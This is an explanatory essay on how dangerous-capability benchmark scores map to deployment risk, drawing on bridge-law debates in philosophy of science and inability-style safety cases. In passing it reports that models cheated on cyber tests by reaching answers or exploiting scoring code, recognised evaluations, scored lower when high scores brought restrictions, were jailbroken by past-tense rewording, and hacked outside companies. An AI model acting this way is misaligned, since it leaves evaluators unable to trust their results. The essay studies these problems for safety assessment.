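# Inferring the real-world risk of deployed AI models from benchmark scores

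## The steps between a test score and a risk estimate

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can use them to compare models. Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators run them before a model's release and use the scores to judge how much harm the model could do once people have it. Getting from the score to that judgement takes several inferences, and researchers disagree about what justifies them.

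In cybersecurity, for example, evaluators often borrow tasks from capture-the-flag competitions. Contestants in these competitions solve security puzzles to find a "flag", a hidden piece of text, and submit it for points (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, 2025). A model solves a task by submitting the right text, and its score is usually the share of tasks it solves.

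Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. For example, in 2025 the developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's danger thresholds, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would find some. Gekker and colleagues point out that an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a reckless release, while one that is too strict needlessly holds back useful models and may make people less likely to trust the next warning.

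### Total risk and marginal risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A benchmark score is the share of test items on which something happened. It isn't the probability of a harm, because people chose the items rather than drawing them at random from the world, and it doesn't measure severity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail proportion. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for where the lines are drawn.

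A risk estimate also depends on whether it counts total or marginal risk. The total risk of cyber-attack is the risk from all sources after the model's release. The marginal risk is the part that the release adds to the existing risk from other models and technologies. A very capable model may add little risk if attackers can already download one nearly as good.

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the estimate depends on which baseline is chosen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. An estimate made this way counts all the help that attackers get from AI, including help that older models already gave them. An estimate would have to start from the day before a new model's release to count only the help that model adds. Both baselines are legitimate, but readers can't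 interpret a figure for "added risk" without knowing its baseline.

### From 40% to a number of attacks

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a set of cyber-attack tasks and it solves 40% of them. An official wants to know the marginal risk of releasing the model, which here means how many more successful attacks a year the release would cause.

Any rule or argument that takes her from the 40% to an answer is a mapping, even if the answer is only "few" or "many". A mapping resembles the "bridge laws" that philosophers of science have long worried about, which link the terms of one theory to the terms of another. A mapping from scores to risk has several steps, and each requires an assumption beyond the score itself.

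| From | To | What the step assumes | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the test items | Ability at that kind of task | The evaluators got the model's best performance, and the model solved the tasks by the skill they meant to test | Elicitation |
| Ability at that kind of task | Performance in real conditions | Real targets resemble the test targets in whatever makes an attack easy or hard | Environment |
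| Performance in real conditions | Success of a particular actor using the model | The actor can get access to the model, use it well and supply what it lacks | Deployment |
| Success of a particular actor | Successful attacks a year | Someone knows roughly how many such actors will try, how often, and against which safeguards | Deployment |
| Successful attacks a year | Resulting harm | Someone knows roughly how much damage an attack does, given how victims defend themselves and recover | Deployment |

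The official asked about attacks, so she could stop at the fourth row. A risk estimate also needs the fifth row, because a thousand defaced websites and one disabled power grid are very different harms.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also treats risk as harm arising from a certain sequence of events. Gekker and colleagues recommend that evaluators work backwards through such a sequence. Evaluators would start with the decision that someone has to make, write a threat model (a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources), work out which abilities would make a critical difference to the people who could cause the harm, and only then set a level of ability to test for. An evaluation designed this way at least has an intended link from score to harm, whereas an official who uses a general-purpose cyber benchmark has to work out that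 link herself.

**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, further training or more computation. Poor elicitation makes a score too low. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside parties drew greater cyber abilities out of certain models than pre-release tests had measured, by building better harnesses (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). With more patient elicitation, the official's 40% might therefore be 60%.

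A score can also be too high because the model saw the test questions in its training data or because it cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and caught all five. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists some of the ways models cheat, such as accessing the answers directly or exploiting the scoring code. Skill at exploiting a flaw in the scoring code is poor evidence of the ability the evaluators meant to measure, because the flaw exists only in the test, although a model that finds shortcuts could be useful to an attacker.

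An example from Gekker and colleagues shows how hard it is to fix this step without weakening the next. Evaluators give a model code with a security flaw and ask it to use the flaw to reach hidden information. If the task was in the training data, the model may write out a remembered solution. If it was not, but the model can search the web, the model may look the flaw up, and the test then measures its ability to use known flaws rather than discover new ones. If the evaluators cut off the internet, they measure discovery more cleanly, but under conditions that no real attacker works under.

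**Environment** covers the differences between the test and the places where a real attack would happen. The degree to which a result holds outside test conditions is called its external validity. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the external validity of cyber tests. Most of these tests measure isolated skills rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Results from tests in which the model reads a program's source code do not reliably transfer to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Scores also vary widely with the choice of tasks, so a result such as "forty per cent of cyber-attack tasks" means little without knowing which tasks were used. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one.

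Real networks also have defenders. Gekker and colleagues observe that if a model's malicious code would set off most basic security products, the model will probably do no damage in a closely monitored network, however well the code runs elsewhere.

**Deployment** covers the remaining steps, which make up most of the chain. Deployment conditions are the users, tools, safeguards, scale and period of use of a released model. The score contains no information about any of them.

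Risk depends first on the attacker's uplift, which is the increase in their chance of success from using the model rather than other available means. Gekker and colleagues work through a case in which the potential attacker is a software developer who already works at a power plant or a similar site. This person hardly needs help scouting the target from outside but may badly need help moving between machines inside the network. If the official's model scored its 40% by solving the scouting tasks and failing the others, it would help this attacker little, but a model that reached 40% by solving different tasks might help a great deal. Bengio and colleagues note that a benchmark may also understate real risk because it counts a model as failing whenever it gets stuck, even when a human could easily have helped it along.

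Risk also depends on the number of attempts. Yu and colleagues show how much this can matter using a different kind of test, one that counts how often a model refuses harmful requests. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates look similar in two categories, at 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hate and toxicity. The researchers multiplied the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how common each kind of request is in a collection of real conversations. They estimated that about 1 in 100,000 queries would be self-harm requests that the model would not refuse, compared with 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. In the official's case, the 40% would also stay the same whether the developer gave the model to ten vetted security firms or let anyone download it, though the number of attacks would presumably differ.

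The last step is to estimate the damage. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), cyber-attacks can cascade between connected systems, and attackers keep adapting to new defences, so a risk model built on past data soon goes out of date. Defenders adapt too, and some will use the same AI model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The answer to the official's question could therefore be negative, meaning that the AI model would reduce the damage overall.

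The steps also affect one another. A model with a reputation for being good at hacking will probably attract more would-be hackers, so multiplying separate estimates of the success rate and the number of attempts won't reliably give the right result.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance on pre-release tests and its behaviour after release. They conclude that test performance does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

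Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark would miss some harms, because they appear only in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee everything that users will try. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training just by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense.

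Tests tend to overstate how useful a model is, but they can either overstate or understate how dangerous it is. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. So the official cannot just lower her 40% by a standard amount.

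The gap is best measured for ordinary usefulness and reliability, where researchers can compare a score with what happened later. They have much less to compare with for serious misuse because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks. For the gravest dangers, people seem to have inferred the gap from the weakness of the individual steps, without yet measuring it.

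Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is a growing cause of the gap between test scores and real-world risk. Bengio and colleagues report that models now make this distinction more often, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic accepts that its own models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

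The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, records no case of an AI system carrying out a real cyber-attack from start to finish without human help. By August 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) had described AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments. A chain of steps that begins with a model's release leaves out this kind of harm.

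### Four answers to the official

People who agree about most of these difficulties still give the official different advice. Some hold that a low enough score can rule out danger, and that a high one should trigger safeguards even if nobody can quantify the risk. Others would convert her 40% into a numerical risk estimate, with experts supplying the figures that the test does not. More cautious advisers want each inference to have its own stated assumptions and evidence, and would let her conclude only what that evidence supports. The most sceptical think risk depends so heavily on who uses a model, for what purpose and behind which safeguards that nobody can infer it from the model's scores at all.

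## How philosophers justify bridge laws between theories

Scientists often have two theories about the same thing. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, while statistical mechanics describes it as many moving molecules. Both theories work, and physicists would like to show that the laws of thermodynamics follow from statistical mechanics. But the mechanics of molecules doesn't include the term "temperature", so laws about temperature can't be deduced from it by logic alone. The deduction also needs a bridge law that links temperature to a feature of the molecules. Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about what justifies adding such a law.

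### Nagel's account of reduction

Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, one theory reduces to another when scientists can derive its laws from the other theory and so explain them. Anderson's *The Reduction of Theories* sets out Nagel's two formal conditions for reduction. **Connectability** requires an assumption linking each term that only the reduced theory uses to terms of the reducing theory. **Derivability** requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory together with those links.

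The usual example is the law for an ideal gas. In thermodynamics, a given amount of gas obeys

PV = kT

where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature measured from absolute zero and k is a constant. In its simplest textbook form, the matching law of statistical mechanics is

PV = (2/3)⟨E⟩

where ⟨E⟩ is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, meaning their average energy of motion. The two laws share P and V but not T. The bridge law supplies the missing connection:

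kT = (2/3)⟨E⟩

Replacing (2/3)⟨E⟩ with kT in the second equation gives the first, and the reduction is complete.

This short version leaves out the number of molecules and most of the physics. Tešić gives a fuller one in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, treating a gas as n tiny spheres of mass m that bounce off each other and off the walls without losing energy. The pressure on a wall is P = (mn/V)⟨v_x²⟩, where v_x is a sphere's speed in the direction of the wall. No direction is special, so ⟨v_x²⟩ is one third of the mean squared speed ⟨v²⟩. A sphere's kinetic energy E is mv²/2, so PV = (2n/3)⟨E⟩.

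Tešić then gives a reason for linking ⟨E⟩ to temperature. Two bodies left in contact long enough reach the same temperature. Suppose two gases press on opposite sides of a frictionless piston. The piston moves until the pressures match, but one gas might still have a few fast molecules and the other many slow ones. The piston then keeps jiggling, which passes energy across until the mean kinetic energies match too. So gases at the same temperature have the same mean kinetic energy. With a suitable constant, T = (2/3k)⟨E⟩, and substitution gives PV = nkT. Heating a sealed, rigid tank from 300 to 600 degrees above absolute zero therefore doubles both the mean kinetic energy and the pressure.

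Even the longer version is a simplification, since real molecules aren't perfectly elastic spheres. Lorenzetti (2024), in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction*, acknowledges that critics find the example imprecise and uses it only because it shows clearly how the method works. Paul Needham objects more strongly, arguing that once the reducing theory includes all the conditions it needs, gas temperature does not reduce to average molecular kinetic energy.

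Derivability alone would make reduction too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that every theory would reduce to itself and to any self-contradictory theory, because anything follows from a contradiction. Nagel added informal conditions to exclude such cases. The theories and the bridge laws must be well established rather than arbitrarily chosen, and the reducing theory must suggest new results or corrections in the science it reduces. These conditions are sensible, but a defender of a bridge law still has to show that it was not arbitrarily chosen.

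### What kind of statement a bridge law is

Nagel considered three readings of the link between temperature and molecular energy. He rejected one of them, that the link is a connection of meaning like the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried", because "temperature" as used in thermodynamics implies nothing about molecules. An engineer could master thermodynamics while believing that matter is continuous.

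The link might instead be a convention. Nobody can see the kinetic energy of a molecule, so physicists could stipulate that ⟨E⟩ is proportional to T and use a thermometer to measure molecular energies. Experiments could not refute this convention, any more than they could refute the decision to divide a foot into twelve inches.

A bridge law might instead be an empirical fact. According to Anderson, Nagel thought that physicists could find molecular energies without measuring temperature. They could then test by experiment whether the two rise together.

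Nagel thought that a bridge law could be a convention or a factual claim, depending on the context. For the link between temperature and molecular energy, the philosopher Theo Kuipers says the choice depends on whether people accept that there is independent evidence for the kinetic theory. The link is a convention if thermometers are the only guide to molecular energy, but it could turn out to be false if there is another guide. Redefining "temperature" as molecular energy would not avoid the issue, because thermodynamics uses the word in its old sense, and somebody would still have to show that the old and new senses pick out the same states.

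Philosophers also disagree about the logical form of a bridge law. The weakest form is a one-way conditional: if a gas has a certain mean kinetic energy, then it has a certain temperature. A biconditional adds the reverse, so each can be inferred from the other. An identity is stronger still, because it makes temperature and mean kinetic energy the same property. Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, held that only identities can support a reduction.

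Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend the weakest form of bridge law. They argue that to derive the higher-level law, a scientist needs only the assurance that the higher-level term applies whenever the lower-level term does. The bridge law is then a factual claim about a correlation, and it need not settle whether the terms refer to two properties or one.

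Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, reply that one-way conditionals can explain individual cases but are not enough to derive laws. Suppose psychologists have a law that people in pain become irritable. Neuroscientists find two brain states, and anyone in either state is in pain and later becomes irritable. They still can't derive the law, because someone might be in pain through a third brain state that nobody has studied.

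This difficulty does not arise in the gas example. Every gas has exactly one mean kinetic energy and one temperature, so a rule that assigns a temperature to each energy covers every gas. Both sides therefore seem right about their own examples. One-way conditionals suffice when the lower-level theory covers every case that the higher-level law covers, but not when it might leave some out.

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues also argue that, in practice, physicists find a bridge law by starting with both theories and looking for a link that makes one derivable from the other. The gas law sets PV equal to kT, and the molecular theory sets it equal to (2/3)⟨E⟩, so simple algebra gives the bridge law. Nagel's presentation suggests instead that a physicist starts with the molecular theory and a known bridge law and then deduces the gas law.

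### The justification gap

Scientists probably do work this way, but if physicists chose the link because it makes the derivation succeed, the derivation's success is weak evidence for the link.

An artificial case shows that a successful derivation is weak support for the bridge laws it uses. Voltage equals current times resistance (Ohm's law), and force equals acceleration times mass (Newton's second law). If "bridge laws" match voltage with force, current with acceleration and resistance with mass, Ohm's law follows from Newton's, but nobody would conclude that electricity is a branch of mechanics. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues can exclude this case because they restrict their account to theories that deal with largely the same things. But two such theories can still allow several different links between their terms.

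Kim raised a related objection, using the example of a bridge law that says a person is in pain if and only if a certain neural state, N1, occurs in that person. He asked why pain occurs with N1 rather than with another neural state, why itching doesn't occur with N1, and why any experience occurs with it at all. A reduction is supposed to explain pain, but this one assumes the connection that most needs explaining. Lorenzetti notes that other philosophers have applied the objection to Nagel's model in general, since its bridge laws are unexplained premises.

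One answer is to expect less from reduction. As Tešić describes their position, Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues welcome explanation but think the main aims are consistency and confirmation. Physicists who use two theories of gases want to know that the theories don't contradict each other, and they want evidence for one to support the other. *Confirmation and Reduction* uses probability theory to argue that a successful reduction allows evidence for one theory to support the other. Tešić finds faults in how the paper models the bridge law, but he reaches a similar result after correcting them. He also notes that, on the paper's account, scientists may have different degrees of confidence in the same bridge law.

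This answers Kim if all that matters is whether a correlation holds. But it gives no reason to believe the correlation holds, and without such a reason we can't safely treat evidence for one theory as evidence for the other.

Another answer appeals to identity. If pain is the neural state, no one has to explain why the two always occur together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, early identity theorists in the philosophy of mind recommended the identity partly because they thought it made for a simpler theory. But simplicity is only a reason to prefer an identity to a correlation that people already accept, and it doesn't show which neural state to identify with pain.

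Lorenzetti calls this missing reason the **justification gap**: what justifies accepting one particular bridge law rather than another? He checks Nagel's three readings against the question. If the link is a convention, it has no justification beyond the decision to adopt it. If it is a connection of meaning, somebody needs a theory of meaning on which "temperature" and "mean kinetic energy" mean the same. If it is an empirical fact, somebody has to test it, and Lorenzetti thinks that nobody can test it directly and independently of the laws in which the two terms appear. (This is less hopeful than Anderson's Nagel, who thought that there were ways to get at molecular energy without a thermometer.)

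The gap also affects accounts of reduction that don't use bridge laws. Some philosophers hold that one theory reduces to another when a suitable mathematical mapping connects their models. For example, physicists can show that the centre of a tightly localised quantum wave follows almost the same path as a particle in classical mechanics. But mathematicians can define endlessly many mappings between any two sets of models, and Lorenzetti asks why this one counts as a reduction when others are only mathematics.

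His own answer is functionalism, the view that something counts as a certain thing if it plays that thing's role. A functionalist about temperature defines it by its relations to other thermodynamic quantities, then looks for a quantity in statistical mechanics that stands in the same relations. Mean kinetic energy is related to pressure and volume just as temperature is, apart from a constant. If temperature is whatever plays that role, then mean kinetic energy counts as temperature in a gas, and the bridge law follows. In the quantum case, a classical particle is anything that behaves as classical mechanics describes, and the mapping shows that the quantum system behaves this way under the right conditions.

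The answer excludes some bad links, such as one between voltage and mechanical force. Voltage's role includes its relations to current and resistance, and force doesn't have those relations. Ohm's law can be matched to Newton's second law only if every term changes its meaning at once. In the gas example, pressure and volume mean the same in both theories, which limits how the other terms can be matched.

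It is less decisive between similar candidates. In a sealed sample of gas, the *total* kinetic energy of the molecules is proportional to PV, just as the mean is, so the gas law alone gives no reason to identify temperature with the mean rather than the total. The total is clearly the wrong choice, because a large tank and a small one can be at the same temperature while the large one holds far more energy. Another part of temperature's role, that bodies in contact come to share a temperature, rules out the total. Tešić's piston argument uses this part.

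So functionalism justifies a link only after someone has described the role well enough, and it can't supply that description. Lorenzetti accepts much of this. He writes that the argument works only if the relations in the two equations capture at least part of what it is to be temperature, and that functionalism may suit some quantities better than others. He also doesn't claim that functionalism is the only way to justify a link.

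To some extent, the functionalist answer replaces the question of why a particular link holds with the question of why a particular role is the right one. That still seems to be progress, at least for temperature, because physicists can check a proposed role against engines, melting points and bodies in contact, which go well beyond the pair of equations that first suggested the link. Pain is a harder case because many philosophers doubt that the way it feels consists in what it does. If they are right, the functionalist answer fails in the case that Kim found most troubling.

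Kim favoured functional reduction and thought that it made bridge laws unnecessary. Others disagree, and Esfeld and colleagues explain why a link between the theories is still needed. Classical genetics defines a gene by its effects on visible traits, such as the colour of a flower. Molecular biology describes DNA and the proteins that cells make from it. Before a biologist can say that a stretch of DNA plays the gene's role, she has to recognise some molecular outcome as the flower's colour, which connects the two vocabularies. This connection may be much easier to defend than "genes are DNA", but it is still an assumption that needs defending.

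The philosophers Eleanor Knox and David Wallace think functionalism should play no part in the mathematical kind of reduction. On their view, to be a liquid is to obey certain equations of flow, so once physicists have derived that large numbers of molecules obey those equations, no further step is needed. Lorenzetti replies that the derivation counts as a reduction of liquids only because of the functional definition. Both sides need the definition, so they seem to disagree mainly about whether it belongs to the reduction or comes before it.

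### Multiple realizability

Many higher-level properties are **multiply realizable**, meaning that different kinds of lower-level state can produce them. Such a property doesn't pair with just one lower-level property. The standard example is pain, which may depend on one kind of brain state in a human and a different kind in an octopus.

Jerry Fodor argued against reduction in *Special Sciences* (1974) with an example from economics. Gresham's law is that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes, strings of shells or signatures on cheques, which have no interesting physical properties in common. A biconditional linking "is a monetary exchange" to a physical description would therefore need an enormous list of physical descriptions joined by "or". Fodor denied that such a list picks out a real kind of thing that could appear in a law of physics.

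In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) describes a higher-level law of the form "if P then Q". Below it are many lower-level laws, "if A1 then B1", "if A2 then B2" and so on, where each A is a way of being P and each B is a way of being Q. An observer who knows that something is A1 can infer that it is P, but one who knows only that it is P can't infer which A it has. One-way conditionals from the lower level to the higher, such as "if A1 then P", therefore hold. A biconditional holds only if it lists every A, and P can't be identified with any single A.

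The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who accept such a list, identifying a higher-level kind with a disjunction of lower-level kinds, even an infinitely long one. This preserves the biconditional, but if the list grows each time somebody finds a new case, it only records which links people have accepted so far and gives no basis for deciding whether to accept the next one.

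Sober attacks a different part of the argument by defending lower-level explanations. He responds to an example from Hilary Putnam, in which a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cube 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the sizes and shapes explain this but a description of every molecule would not, because the molecules could have been different without changing the result.

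Sober replies that explaining too much is different from failing to explain. The peg's colour is irrelevant because it has no effect on whether the peg fits, but its molecules do have an effect. He compares them with the carcinogens in cigarette smoke. If different brands contain different carcinogens, chemists who identify them are still finding out why smokers get cancer. Putnam preferred the more general explanation because scientists look for laws, but Sober points out that there are also laws about the details.

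This is a good reply to the claim that lower-level facts can't explain individual events. It is less useful for carrying a general law from one level to another, because the chemist who has studied one brand doesn't yet know what is in the others.

David Lewis and Kim proposed recovering stronger links by making them local. Pain in general may not match any single brain state, but pain in humans might match one and pain in octopuses another. Esfeld and colleagues give a deliberately artificial example in which humans are in pain if and only if their "c-fibres" are active, and octopuses if and only if their "b-fibres" are. Each species then has its own biconditional, and the theory of pain splits into one theory per species.

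Local links are easier to justify because each needs evidence only about its own group, but for the same reason they can't be extended to a new group without new evidence. Esfeld and colleagues also think that local links destroy what made psychology useful, which was its ability to find a single pattern across physically different creatures. Psychology can't define "pain-in-humans" or "pain-in-octopuses" in its own terms, and nothing at the neural level unites them. Kim conceded that a property treated this way has been reduced "eliminatively", meaning it no longer counts as a single scientific property.

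Esfeld and colleagues propose instead to draw the finer distinctions within the higher-level science. If two realizers differ physically, they should also differ somewhere in their effects, and a biologist could use those differences to define subtypes of a gene in the terms of genetics. Each subtype could then match one molecular kind and still be recognisable as a subtype of the same gene. This works only if the differences in effects can be described in the terms of the higher-level science, which may not always be possible.

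Temperature is multiply realizable too. An oven emptied of air still has a temperature because it is full of radiation, but it contains no molecules to have a mean kinetic energy. The bridge law from the gas example therefore holds only for gases. Physicists can still treat temperature as a single property because bodies of all these kinds settle at a common temperature when they can exchange heat.

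### Measuring temperature without a trusted thermometer

All these arguments assume that physicists already know what the temperature of a gas is and can compare it with something else. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang asks how anyone came to know that temperature.

Suppose an early experimenter wants to measure temperature with a column of mercury. She can see the length of the column but not the temperature, so she needs a rule that converts length into temperature. The obvious rule is that mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. To test it, she would have to compare the length of the column with the true temperature at many points. But she can only find the true temperature with a thermometer, and she can't trust a thermometer until she has tested the rule. Chang calls this the **problem of nomic measurement**, where "nomic" means "involving a law".

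If an experimenter marks the freezing and boiling points of water on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, then divides the space between the marks into a hundred equal parts, the two thermometers will agree at those points but disagree between them. At least one of the liquids must expand unevenly, but comparing the thermometers does not reveal which.

Chang answers that scientists only needed a standard that was good enough to start from and that they could correct later. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They then built simple instruments that showed whether one thing was hotter than another without giving a number, and they trusted these partly because they mostly agreed with touch. Once they trusted the instruments, they could use them to correct touch. If somebody holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both in lukewarm water, the water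 feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and people came to trust that reading over what their hands felt.

Numerical thermometers needed fixed points, and these also needed correction. The boiling point of water varies with air pressure and even with the vessel, so experimenters had to learn which conditions kept it steady. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing any true temperatures. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree across the whole scale. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities.

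Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer, since two mercury thermometers that disagree can't both be right, but it couldn't prove a type accurate, because air thermometers that agree might all be wrong in the same way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that it no longer depended on how any particular substance expands. To apply this definition, he and James Joule had to measure how real gases depart from ideal behaviour. They did this with ordinary thermometers, which physicists then corrected using the results.

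Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, and they trust the new one where the two disagree. The rule linking mercury to temperature began as something close to a convention and became an empirical claim once experimenters had other instruments to test it against. Chang doesn't think the process guarantees truth, and the corrections might never have converged. For temperature they did, and the agreement between thermometers that work on quite different physical principles is hard to explain as a shared mistake.

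## The view that low scores can rule out danger and high scores should trigger safeguards

AI developers mostly treat a low enough score on a dangerous-capability evaluation as evidence that a model is safe to release, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it is dangerous. They add safeguards after a high score because they can no longer cite a low one, which is their simplest argument for safety.

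The reasoning is that some harms require a particular ability. Suppose blacking out a certain power grid requires finding a security flaw that its operators don't know about. If a model can't find such flaws even with skilled help, nobody can use it for that part of the attack, however many people try. If it can find them, there may still be no blackout, because attackers may never get access to the model or the grid's own engineers may use it to find the flaws first.

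This needs much less than a full mapping from scores to risk. A developer needs only a one-way link: if the model could make the attack possible, it would score above a certain threshold. The developer doesn't have to know how many attackers there are or how much harm a blackout would do.

### How an inability argument works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", according to a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The simplest kind for an AI model is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that even without safeguards, the model can't do what the harm requires. For a capable model, the developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop it from causing harm, or that it would reliably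 behave well.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyber-attacks. The developer starts with threat models. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, uses an AI system to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer can't test every threat model, so it tests at least those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If the system can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

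Next the developer works out what level of ability would matter. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical background to a nation state that might spend as much as $1 billion on one operation. The data analyst is in the second tier, just below the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the system doesn't let the analyst perform as well as an apprentice, which would count as uplift.

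A developer can't test whether a model is dangerous by letting a data analyst use it to attack a real power station. It uses proxy tasks instead, in this case two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. For a low score to rule out danger, failure on the puzzles has to imply failure in a real attack. This inference still holds if unrealistic features make the test easier than a real attack. For example, if the puzzles have no defenders and the model still fails, it would presumably fail against a defended network too. But if the testers cut off the internet or withhold tools that a real attacker would have, a low score is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

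The developer then needs a threshold, ideally based on an experiment that measures how many of the puzzles analysts and apprentices solve with only internet search. Suppose analysts solve 10% and apprentices 35%. If analysts using the AI system solve 15%, they are still well short of an apprentice. The developer should also test the system working by itself, because someone with technical skills could build a harness that achieves more than a person typing questions. If the official's model scored its 40% on these puzzles without human help, the inability argument would fail.

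Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold before the test, because arguments about where to set it are much worse once everyone knows the score. They also recommend testing at the threshold and at levels near it, so that evaluators can see how close a model is getting.

The last step is to show that the testers drew out the model's full ability. How hard they must try depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an analyst with a budget of $1,000. For a nation state, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. A model might also underperform deliberately (sandbagging). In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that current models were very unlikely to be capable of this. That assumption no longer holds up well, because models in later experiments scored lower when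 a high score would bring restrictions.

Some error will remain, so the developer can add a margin by setting the threshold below the score that worries it. If apprentices solve 35%, for example, the developer could set the threshold at 25%.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or ways in which the argument could fail. A developer in a hurry to release may choose puzzles that its model is bad at. Volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers. The template counts uplift only as a rise in skill, but a model might let an attacker hit a thousand targets instead of ten without making him more skilled. The template also can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to watch for new ones after release, revise the argument when one appears and take the model offline if necessary.

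The template makes these assumptions explicit, but someone still has to supply evidence for them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but cautions that such a safety case might not be sound or sufficient even for near-term systems.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent attempts at an attack and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is

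(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the highest plausible rate. The answer is close to 3/n, so 300 failures give an upper bound of about 1%, with 95% confidence.

An attacker who tries 300 times, with a 1% chance of success each time, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So if attackers can try as often as the testers did, a test with no successes doesn't rule out that one of them will succeed.

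This matters more for some harms than others. A hacker may be able to run an attack program thousands of times at little cost and see immediately when it works, so a 1% success rate could be very useful. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need weeks and scarce materials for each attempt. Also, an inability argument usually concerns a fairly high success rate. If apprentices solve 35% of the puzzles, 300 failures are overwhelming evidence that the model is worse than apprentices at them.

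Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials testers need under two standards. In red-team evaluations, testers play the attacker and usually count harmful outputs instead of solved tasks, but the arithmetic is the same. The first standard is that a model with a given harm rate should have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs. The second is based on how much a test with no harmful outputs lowers the odds that the model has that harm rate rather than one half as high.

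| Harm rate to detect | Trials for under 5% chance of a clean result | Trials to halve the odds | Trials to cut the odds 10-fold | Trials to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
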